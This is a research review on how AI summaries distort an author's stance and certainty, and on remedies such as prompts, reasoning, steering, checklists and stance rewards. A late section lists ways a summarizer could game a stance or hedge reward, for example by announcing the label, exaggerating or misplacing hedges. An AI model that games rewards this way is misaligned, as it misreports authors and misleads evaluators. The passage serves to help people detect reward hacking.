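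Specialists interpreted generics more cautiously than laypeople did. Psychologists rated them 0.32 points lower on how widely they applied, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower. Experts in other fields didn't differ significantly from laypeople, so expertise in an unrelated field probably doesn't help much in judging a medical claim. A medical researcher who writes "statins reduce heart attacks" for her colleagues can expect them to discount it, but someone who reads the same words in a chatbot's summary may not. ChatGPT-5 rated the generics 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher, so the chatbot may not discount the claim either.

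Psychologists also distinguished more sharply than laypeople between the generic and the past tense. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, found no significant difference between the two among 101 English-speaking adults. They took 18 real news headlines, such as "Plasma Therapy Helps Critically Ill Covid-19 Patients", and rewrote each one in the past tense ("helped") and with "some" ("helps some"). Readers estimated that the treatment would work for 54.2% of the group when the headline used the generic, 55.0% when it used the past tense, and 50.0% when it included "some".

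This matters for Peters and Chin-Yee's counts of broadened results, because the totals for the older models depended on verb tense. If lay readers hardly notice tense, many of those changes may have done them little harm, though they could still mislead specialists.

The estimates also suggest that readers don't take a generic statement about a treatment to mean that it works for everyone. Clelland and Haigh cite earlier research in which people read "Lorches have purple feathers", a sentence about an invented creature, and guessed that over 90% of Lorches had them. Estimates for treatments may be lower because readers already know that medicines don't always work, whereas they know nothing else about Lorches.

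Neither study tested "X worked in this trial". Since adding "some" had an effect and changing the tense didn't, an explicit limit such as "in this trial" would probably help lay readers more than the past tense alone. The benefit could be small, because "some" lowered the estimates by only about four points. Clelland and Haigh point out that they measured how people interpreted headlines, not whether a headline would lead anyone to accept a medication.

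### Removing doubt and adding force

Belem and colleagues found that most models drop a "may" more often than they add one. The generics study offers some evidence of how this affects readers, who gave the hedged versions of its sentences lower ratings on all three scales. Dropping the hedge would therefore make a finding seem a little more credible and more widely applicable than its author intended. But the differences in credibility and impact are small, and four of the six hedged sentences each person saw used "the study suggests" instead of "might".

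*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes how larger effects could arise when people leave it to an AI system to form and uphold their beliefs, which then affects how they act. The paper calls this "belief offloading". Someone who does this with summaries would presumably adopt the summary's certainty too. The paper defines and classifies belief offloading but doesn't test whether firmer wording makes it worse.

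In *Language matters*, Kuang and Bicchieri (2024) ran two studies, with 2,903 people in total, and found that compliance with a message about a norm depended on which kind of expression the message used and how. Earlier researchers had used expressions such as "should", "appropriate" and "approved" interchangeably in such messages. So a summary that rewords a recommendation, for example from "the city should fund advice" to "funding advice would be appropriate", may change what readers do as well as what they think the author wants. However, the studies tested messages about norms, and a city budget isn't a norm that an individual reader can comply with.

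Stronger wording doesn't necessarily make readers more likely to comply. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Use soft language to communicate how groups think people should behave* describes an experiment in which 424 undergraduates read messages about healthy eating or responsible drinking. Some messages described what people do, while others said that people thought one "should" or "must" do something. The experiment tested whether the second kind threatens readers' sense of freedom, and Harvard advises using soft language. If that advice carries over to policy, a summary that changes "should" to "must" could lose the author support, because a councillor who would have considered a recommendation may resent an order.

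None of this shows whether "people should" affects readers' behaviour more than "people do" when a model swaps one for the other in a summary. The answer may also depend on the reader. "Most cities fund legal advice" could persuade a councillor who wants to keep up with other cities, even if she ignores claims about what cities should do.

### Search summaries that take a side

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that slanted summaries affect opinions on public issues. The researchers showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and the control group's pages had none.

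Summaries stressing benefits made attitudes more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations, and summaries stressing harms made them less favourable by 0.27. An effect of 0.25 means the average person who saw the summary was more favourable than about 60% of the control group. Summaries stressing harms also shifted people's intended behaviour (by 0.21) and their support for related policies (by 0.23). Summaries stressing benefits had no significant effect on either, but the two kinds of summary did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

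These effects are modest and come from a single page, but they could matter if millions of people see the same slant. Summaries stressing benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic and on those who trusted AI more. People who ask for a summary of an unfamiliar article probably resemble both groups.

The control group saw no summary, so the experiment doesn't compare an altered summary with a faithful one. Readers of the two opposing summaries ended up about half a standard deviation apart in attitude, which shows that the slant mattered and not just the presence of a summary. But one summary was a case for something and the other a case against it, and changing "unjust" to "raises questions of fairness" would probably have a much smaller effect.

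In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), people who talked to a politically biased model were more likely to adopt opinions and make decisions that matched its bias, even when the bias was against their own party. This result may not apply to summaries, which can't answer a reader's objections as a chatbot can.

### Readers of a column and readers of its summary

No experiment seems to compare people who read an opinion piece with people who read only its AI summary. A UCLA project may come closest. It examines how model summaries alter the political lean, framing and facts of news about Israel and Palestine, and uses surveys to see how this changes readers' perceptions of antisemitism and Islamophobia. The project's page describes the design but gives no results.

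The missing experiment would randomly assign readers to one of five texts: the original article, a model's ordinary summary, or one of three edited summaries of the same length and with the same claims. The first edited summary would state the author's judgments at full strength without attribution, the second would tone them down, and the third would keep them at full strength and attribute them to the author. A sixth group would read nothing on the subject.

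Readers would then answer one set of questions about the author's position, such as whether she wants the city to pay for every tenant and what would change her mind, and another about their own opinions. A toned-down summary might mislead readers about the author without changing their own views on evictions. That would harm her more than it would harm the public debate. Researchers could also give participants a small sum and let them donate some of it to a tenants' charity. A week later, they could ask participants who had said that the arrangements were unjust.

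The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between two groups, the size of Xu and colleagues' effect on attitudes, researchers would need about 250 people in each group. For a difference of 0.1, which seems more realistic for a few changed words, they would need about 1,570 in each. They would also need many articles, since one column about evictions might be unusually persuasive. Companies could run such an experiment more easily than universities. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* covers 152,634 people and includes a randomized field experiment on summaries of vehicle reviews. The experiment varied whether the summaries gave strengths and weaknesses or only strengths, and whether a label credited them to AI or a human editor.

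### What the three views can take from this

People who want summaries to keep the author's position at its original strength can cite the purchase experiment only against reversed verdicts. Against smaller changes, they must rely mainly on the argument that misreporting an author is wrong even if it affects no one. The studies of generics also suggest that preserving explicit limits matters more than preserving verb tense.

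Xu and colleagues' results give those who want toned-down summaries a good reason to worry about slant, because a summary that takes a side seems to persuade some readers. But Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025), in *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, found that AI's neutral, measured tone can also make misinformation more convincing, particularly on human rights. This is consistent with Feroz and Kunst's worry about rewritten false headlines.

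Readers' preferences give some support to attribution. In the generics study, 64% of the people who chose a wording for a typical finding preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", while 16% chose the past tense and 6% the bare generic. Some explained that "suggests" balanced confidence with caution, but one complained that nobody needs a study to say that something "might" work. "This study suggests" both names a source and weakens the claim, so its popularity doesn't show that people would like "the author says" as much. None of these experiments tested whether readers who see "the author calls this unjust" are less likely to adopt the judgment than readers who see "this is unjust", or whether they still remember a week later that the judgment was the author's.

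## Can evaluation and training preserve an author's position?

Researchers have tried to stop models from altering an author's position with better instructions, less random word choice, extra reasoning, and programs that steer or check the text. Most attempts helped a little or not at all, and some made the problem worse. One difficulty is that nobody has established why models do this.

### Suspected causes

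The main suspected cause of overconfident summaries is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to pick answers that sound confident, this training teaches the language model to write that way.

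*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found signs of a bias against expressed doubt in human preferences, a reward model, and trained models. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with words of certainty 0.82, and statements with words of doubt −1.86. Human raters also disliked doubt but did not especially favor expressed certainty. Models trained with RLHF used more words of certainty than of doubt, while versions without RLHF used more words of doubt. Because plain statements scored highest, deleting "may" would raise a model's reward more than adding "definitely".

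Newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the top model in a standard ranking, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. All five tended to score a wrong answer lower when it was hedged. Hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. Several also penalized long answers, which might lower the scores of answers with qualifiers too, but the long answers in that test had almost three times as many words as the short ones, far more than a few hedges would add.

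All of this concerns question answering, where a person who wants a straight answer has some reason to dislike the model's hedges. Hedges in a summary express the author's doubt, not the model's, so Belem and colleagues treat RLHF as one hypothesis about why rewriting changes certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee also suspect RLHF, and note that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, broadened claims less than most other new models. This is weak evidence because ChatGPT-4.5 differed from the others in many ways. Anthropic also trains its Claude models on preferences, but their summaries stayed fairly close to the abstracts, so such training doesn't inevitably broaden claims.

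Evaluators may also favour familiar arguments. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 essays that people had written for 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. The researchers also tested six automatic evaluators, including reward models and LLM judges. Among the human essays, the evaluators favoured arguments shared by several writers over unique ones in 59 to 75% of debates, and the preference was statistically significant for five of the six. When a person and a model had made the same main argument, five evaluators favoured the model's essay in at least 89% of debates, while the sixth, a reward model for creative writing, showed no clear preference.

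A common argument may be better than a rare one, and the study didn't measure which arguments were good. The evaluators also had no source text to compare the essays with. Still, if a developer used a similar evaluator to train a summarizer, it might give a high score to a summary that replaced the tenants author's complaint about fairness with a familiar point about the cost of homelessness.

The models' essays were also more hedged than the people's, and fewer of them took a strong side on yes-or-no questions (63.4%, compared with 76.1% of the people's). This can be consistent with a bias against doubt, because a writer can avoid taking a position without sounding unsure. Evaluators could penalize "I'm not sure this works" but reward "policy should balance the needs of all parties". Training would then make findings sound more certain and recommendations blander, which roughly matches the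 results of the tests of certainty and of slanted news. This is a guess, and nobody has tested it on summaries.

Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen the claims they agree with. They asked the models for their own view of each scientific finding, compared it with how the wording had shifted, and found no meaningful correlation (about −0.1). Learned genre conventions are a more plausible explanation for the shifts. Science journalists favour confident wording and radiologists have set phrases for degrees of doubt, so a model that imitates each genre would change certainty more in news-style rewrites. The models did, but they also changed certainty when asked only to paraphrase, which genre can't explain.

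A model can also learn from human-written summaries to shift an author's position. *P3SUM* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) used a program that labels texts as left, centre or right to compare news articles with their human-written summaries in two standard training collections. The summary's label differed from the article's in 57% of cases in CNN/DM and 60.8% in XSum. ChatGPT was more likely to move its own summary to the right after seeing an example summary that had moved right, and likewise for the left.

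The 60.8% figure is doubtful. In 37.8% of cases, the label changed from left to right. XSum's summaries are single sentences from the BBC, and the labelling program was trained on American political news. It seems more likely that the program mislabels short British texts than that BBC editors reversed the political leaning of a third of their articles.

### Instructions that backfire

The easiest remedy is to ask the model to be careful. Peters and Chin-Yee tried two such prompts in addition to a plain request for a summary. In one, they told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, an instruction that had improved accuracy on other tasks in earlier research. In the other, they told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion, compared with only 20 of the abstracts themselves.

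| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Across all the models, the step-by-step prompt made no significant difference, while the accuracy prompt multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). If half of the summaries contained a broad conclusion without the accuracy prompt, about 66% would with it. Claude was the exception. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt, since Claude's worst result in the table is far better than LLaMA's best.

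Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who try not to think of a pink elephant and end up thinking of it more, though they caution against reading human psychology into a model. A simpler explanation may be that the instruction "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't specify that "reduces" is less accurate than "reduced". It might even encourage a more formal, authoritative style.

Belem and colleagues gave models more specific instructions, first to keep the meaning, then also not to add unsupported content, and finally also not to change the certainty of the original. With all three instructions, the share of scientific sentences whose certainty changed fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases, and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news-style rewrites.

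Only the instruction about certainty removed the bias towards sounding more certain. In the final paraphrases, 19.4% sounded more certain than the source and about 21% less certain, so the errors were nearly balanced. That balance would help someone averaging hundreds of findings, but not an author whose "may" has disappeared, because adding a "may" to someone else's sentence doesn't restore hers. Some of the roughly 40% error that remained is probably noise from the judge.

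Asking older models to preserve an article's political leaning had mixed effects. When Liu, Feng and colleagues gave Vicuna this instruction, the share of its summaries that kept the article's label rose from 42.7% to 48.1% on CNN/DM but fell from 53.2% to 46.0% on XSum.

### Less randomness and more reasoning

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At 0, the model always chooses the most probable word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. If half of the summaries had contained a broad conclusion at 0.7, about 19% would at 0. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend the lower setting for important work. But when Belem and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, certainty distortion rose by 9 to 20%, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes made claims sound more certain.

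The studies used different models, tasks and measures, so both results can be right. Lowering the temperature makes a model produce its most probable wording more often. At temperature 0, it will always keep the hedge if "may reduce" is even slightly more probable than "reduces", and always drop it if "reduces" is slightly more probable. This suggests that no single temperature setting will protect authors' positions in general.

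Reasoning looks more promising. Liu and colleagues' *Stance Drift* had models write arguments and then read the stance back from them. The study first tried several simple remedies on GPT-4o mini, which had a stance preservation rate of 0.570 without them. Worked examples raised the rate to 0.573, an instruction to compare each draft with the intended stance raised it to 0.586, and asking the model to name the stance before picking its letter raised it to 0.589. Shuffling the answer options didn't help either.

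They then added three changes to GPT-5.4, one after another:

| Set-up | Stance preservation rate |
|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 0.593 |
| Told to check its work against the stance or argument | 0.613 |
| Told to check it as an impartial third party would | 0.637 |
| The same, with more reasoning before answering | 0.775 |

The last step gave by far the largest gain. The share of all results in which a moderate stance came back as an extreme one fell from 0.328 with the standard prompts to 0.119 with all three changes. But with the checking instructions alone, 25.2% of the arguments written to express plain agreement came back as disagreement, up from 7.6%. Extra reasoning cut this to 1.0%, but it also lowered the success rate for preserving neutral arguments from 0.721 to 0.607, perhaps because more reasoning about an argument's stance can lead a model to infer one that isn't there.

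Liu and colleagues didn't test extra reasoning without the checking instructions, so it isn't clear whether both are necessary. The same model, GPT-5.4, wrote and read the arguments, so the gain could come from better writing, better reading, or both. Unlike the model in this experiment, a summarizer can compare its draft with the author's own words. Given time to do so, it would probably catch many dropped conditions and recommendations stated more strongly than the author made them, but no one appears to have measured this.

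### Steering a summary towards the article's politics

Liu, Feng and colleagues built P3SUM, a system that intervenes while it generates a summary. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so a checking program can only assess the words written so far. P3SUM uses a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and refines it into a full summary over 1,000 steps. At every step, the program that labels political leaning can assess a rough draft of the entire text.

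If S is the model's current table of scores for each possible word at each position, the system adjusts it as follows:

S′ = S + λ∇f(y | S)

Here y is the article's leaning (left, centre or right), and f(y | S) is how strongly the labelling program assigns that leaning to the draft. The gradient ∇f shows which changes to the scores would raise f fastest, and λ sets the size of the change. The system then picks likely words, adds a little noise and repeats.

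Liu, Feng and colleagues counted a summary as successful if it had the same label as the article. P3SUM succeeded on 54.4% of articles in a collection of political news, 55.3% in CNN/DM and 54.8% in XSum. The best competing systems reached 53.5%, 48.7% and 53.2%. The researchers report P3SUM's advantage as up to 13.7%, a relative figure that amounts to less than seven percentage points.

Steering had a larger effect than these comparisons suggest. Without it, the same diffusion model scored only 33.7% on political news and 39.5% on CNN/DM. Steering brought this small and rather weak summarizer up to the level of much larger models or slightly above, but nearly half of its summaries with steering still had the wrong label.

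The method also had drawbacks. Refining a summary 1,000 times is slow, and P3SUM's summaries shared fewer words with the reference summaries than the best ordinary summarizer's did, scoring 41.1 against 46.2 on CNN/DM. This could mean that they were worse, but the references had often shifted the article's politics, so a summary that preserved the article's politics might have good reason to differ from its reference.

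A more basic problem is that the same program steered the summaries and graded them. In one of the paper's own examples, an article about President Biden's election described a divided country and said that a Republican Senate, a conservative Supreme Court and hostile Trump supporters would limit his response. An older summarizer, T5, reported those limits almost word for word, but its summary failed because the program labelled it left-leaning and the article centrist. P3SUM matched the article's label and passed by writing about differences between groups of voters and leaving out what the article said about Biden's prospects.

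The researchers also fault T5's summary for getting the Senate wrong, since the Democrats later won control. But the article mentions a Republican Senate, so the summary was faithful on that point by the usual definition.

A scale with three positions can't detect most of the changes that matter to an author. "Must fund", "should fund" and "could consider funding" would probably all count as left-leaning. Nobody seems to have built a direct successor with a finer scale or a current model. Developers could build one without a diffusion model, by having a system write several ordinary summaries, compare each with the article and keep the closest. Belem and colleagues propose this method as one remedy for changes in certainty.

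Liu, Feng and colleagues also point out that anyone who can steer a summary towards the article's politics can steer it towards an extreme instead. They planned to restrict access to their model for that reason.

### Writing doubt down as a field

A summarizer might keep more qualifications if it first wrote them down separately from the claims. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) tested a version of this on AI agents' memory notes, which are short records of earlier conversations. Agents compress these notes to save space, and a rumour can end up recorded as fact.

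Kwon wrote 60 claims as notes in two forms. One form put the source and certainty in brackets after the claim, and the other put them on separate lines labelled SOURCE and CERTAINTY. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compressed each note together with seven unrelated ones into a total of 25 or 12 words. A model that saw only the compressed text judged whether the text still presented the claim as qualified.

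| Model | Labelled fields | Bracketed aside | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 14.4% | 15.8 points |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 56.1% | 40.8% | 15.3 points |
| Haiku 4.5, with 60 new claims | 28.6% | 13.1% | 15.6 points |

Kwon publicly committed to a prediction before testing new claims, which makes the result more convincing. The effect also isn't limited to a few claims, since labelled fields did better for 37 claims and worse for two in Haiku's first test.

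Kwon varied the format to find out why labelled fields worked. Adding labels helped both models, by 9.7 and 12.8 points. Padding the bracketed version with an irrelevant sentence helped neither. Stating the source and certainty in full sentences, such as "This came from Y. It is Z", did about as well as labelled fields on both models, though the test was too small to show that the two formats are equivalent. This is encouraging for summaries, because people usually want to read them as prose.

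One of Kwon's pilot tests shows why the order of steps matters. A program detected when a note had lost a qualification and asked the model to restore it. The model repaired eight of ten notes, but the final results didn't improve, because the model restored the qualifications in brackets and the next round of compression removed them.

A summarizer can't rewrite an author's article as a list of fields, but it could make such a list before writing the summary. Kwon's fields cover the claim, its source, its certainty and its date. They have no place for the force of a recommendation or for a condition, so an argumentative text would need more of them. For the tenants passage, the notes might look like this:

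| Claim | Kind | Strength | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 of 100 tenants with advice kept their homes, and 45 of 100 without | finding | plain | first trial only |
| Advice reduced arrears | finding | "may" | none given |
| Leaving tenants to face a court alone is unjust | value judgment | plain | none given |
| City funds advice for every tenant facing eviction | recommendation | "should" | unless the second trial fails |

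A simple program can check part of such a record. Kwon's version rejects a record if the original text contains a hedge but the certainty field is set to "asserted", or if the text names a speaker but the source field is empty. A similar rule could reject a recommendation with an empty strength field, but it couldn't detect whether the finished summary kept the "should".

The experiment's task differs considerably from summarizing an opinion piece. Kwon wrote all the claims, both models came from one company, and the effect was small when the models had more room. Fields also worked badly when sources disagreed. In one example, sales staff said that the Helsinki office managed a client, but the account plan listed Berlin. A single SOURCE field had to hold both. An article that quotes a minister and her critics would raise the same problem in almost every paragraph.

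### Checklists

An LLM judge that gives one score for faithfulness might miss a dropped "may" in an otherwise accurate summary. A checklist makes the judge check for such omissions. For *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a model write 30 questions about summaries. Several ask whether the summary presents speculation as fact. Others ask whether it omits a hedge or an important condition, or attributes an opinion to someone who didn't express it.

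A judge answers each question on a scale from 1 to 10. The system averages the answers in each group, and a small neural network combines the averages into a verdict of faithful or unfaithful. The network learns each group's weight from English summaries that people have labelled.

Sheth and colleagues tested the method on news summaries in eight other languages, with a large Qwen model as the judge. The method averaged 74.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, 70.1% for asking the same model directly for a verdict, and 72.0% for the best rival checklist. Its accuracy ranged from 85.5% in Spanish to 64.7% in Amharic, and in Burmese asking directly for a verdict worked better.

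The improvement is useful, but it is in faithfulness as a whole. The study doesn't show how well the judge answers the questions about hedges, which are the ones that matter here. The checklist thoroughly covers claims that sound too certain, but none of its questions is specifically about whether the summary has softened a judgment or a recommendation. A summary that changed "is unjust" to "raises questions of fairness" could pass nearly all of them. To protect authors from both overstatement and softening, a developer would have to add questions such as "Does the summary recommend the action less firmly than the source does?"

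### Do the arguments for and against a policy survive?

A summary can state every recommendation correctly and still omit the reasons against them. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues devised a test for this in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026). They treated each provision of a proposal before the European Parliament as a point that speakers can support or attack. A model then identified the arguments in both the debate and the summary, and decided which provision or earlier argument each one supported or attacked.

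Each provision starts with a strength of 0.5. Arguments for it raise the strength towards 1, and arguments against it lower it towards 0. Suppose a debate about funding legal advice has three arguments on each side, each with a strength of 0.2. The sides cancel out, and the provision stays at 0.5. If a summary keeps all three arguments in favour but only one against, the combined strength of those in favour is:

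1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 0.488

The provision's strength in the summary is then:

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.488 − 0.2) = 0.644

A contested policy now looks fairly popular, although every sentence in the summary may be accurate.

Cunningham and colleagues applied the test to Claude Sonnet's and Claude Haiku's summaries of two debates, measuring how many provisions stayed on the same side of 0.5. In Sonnet's summaries, only 26% did for one debate and 53% for the other. Haiku's figures were 19% and 47%. A standard measure of similarity in meaning scored all four summaries between 0.82 and 0.84, so it would not have revealed these differences.

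In one example, a provision asked the Commission and member states to continue the Better Regulation programme. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Haiku's summary contained three arguments for the provision and only one against it.

The low percentages exaggerate the problem, as the same example shows. Sonnet's summary counts as a failure because 0.47 and 0.54 fall on different sides of 0.5, but both indicate a fairly even debate. A second measure counts a provision as preserved if the strength is within 0.1 of the original. By this measure, Sonnet preserved 52% and 40% of the provisions, and Haiku preserved 30% and 0%.

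Claude Haiku's sorting of arguments was also unreliable. In a separate test, it matched human labels for 68% of argument pairs, and people agreed with one another on only 77%. In Sonnet's summary, Haiku counted a remark that the report was "a response to increasing problems" as support for Better Regulation, which is a doubtful reading.

For a single author's text, the test could show whether a summary keeps her reasons and the objections she concedes. It would detect if the summary dropped the charge of injustice from the case for funding advice. But it would miss a change from "should" to "must", because both versions recommend the same act for the same reasons. The test can therefore complement a measure of stance or certainty but can't replace one.

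### Rewarding a model for preserving stance

Any of these checks could become a training signal. Liu and colleagues suggest using the stance preservation rate as a reward, Sheth and colleagues suggest building rewards from checklist answers, and Belem and colleagues propose training that penalizes changes in certainty. None of the three papers reports training a model this way.

A reward for summaries could work like this. A reader model labels the author's stance in the article and again in the summary, and the summarizer earns a point if the labels match. Everything then depends on the reader model, and current ones misread moderate positions. In Liu and colleagues' comparison with people, GPT-5.4's labels matched the majority's label 47% of the time, while individual people's labels matched it 74% of the time. (Each person's own vote counted towards the majority, which helps the human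 figure a little.)

Training a summarizer with such a reader could make its summaries less accurate. Suppose a summary is rewarded when its label matches the article's. People label the article as plain disagreement, but GPT-5.4 labels the summary and mistakes plain disagreement for strong, as it did in that comparison. An accurate summary would then get no reward. The summarizer would learn to write something milder until the labels matched, and people would find the result too mild. If GPT-5.4 labelled both texts, it would make the same mistake on the article. The accurate summary would then be rewarded, but so would one that turned plain disagreement into outrage.

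Removing a known bias from the evaluator only partly helps. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that distinguishes hedged answers from unhedged ones, and subtracted that component before the model computed its score. The penalty for hedging shrank in all five reward models. But removing the penalty doesn't make a reward model check whether the author hedged. It might give similar scores to a summary that kept the author's "may" and one that dropped it.

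### How a summarizer could game the reward

Training finds whatever earns points, including shortcuts that nobody intended. Suppose the reader model labels the tenants passage as strong support for funding legal advice. Each of these invented summaries would probably do well on a simple reward:

| Summary | Reward it exploits | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The article is about evictions. The author strongly supports funding legal advice." | Matching stance labels | States the label but drops the reasons and the condition |
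| "The author furiously demands that the city must fund advice for every tenant." | Matching stance labels | Exaggerates freely, since the scale has nothing above strong support |
| "It may be worth noting that advice reduced arrears." | Counting hedges | Copies "may" but attaches it to the wrong thing |
| "The author says the city should fund advice." | Checking only the claims it mentions | Avoids every difficult claim and drops the condition |

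Penalizing one kind of error can produce the opposite error. Fein and colleagues found that some reward models penalized long answers after developers had curated their data to stop the models from favouring them. A summarizer that loses points for every missing hedge might likewise start adding hedges that aren't in the source.

The most direct check is for people, and reader models not used in the training, to label the same summaries. If only the training reader's scores keep rising, the summarizer has learned to score well with that particular reader. Evaluators can also delete sentences that merely announce the author's stance and score what remains. This would expose the first summary in the table, where nothing else conveys her position. But they shouldn't treat every such sentence as cheating, because a faithful summary also uses sentences like "the author says the city should fund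 advice" to attribute a recommendation.

Evaluators need a finer scale that counts exaggeration as an error. If readers place the author at 80 out of 100, a summary at 95 should lose as many points as one at 65. Evaluators should also test summaries of articles that take no side. The drop in neutral arguments when GPT-5.4 reasoned for longer suggests that a model trained to preserve stances could start inventing them.

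The easiest way to catch copied cues is to edit the source and summarize it again. An evaluator could take the tenants passage and change "should" to "could", move "may" from the sentence about arrears to the one about the trial, or delete "unless the second trial fails". The new summary should reflect the edit and otherwise keep the same meaning. A summarizer that has learned to write "must" for every advocate will still write it after "should" becomes "could".
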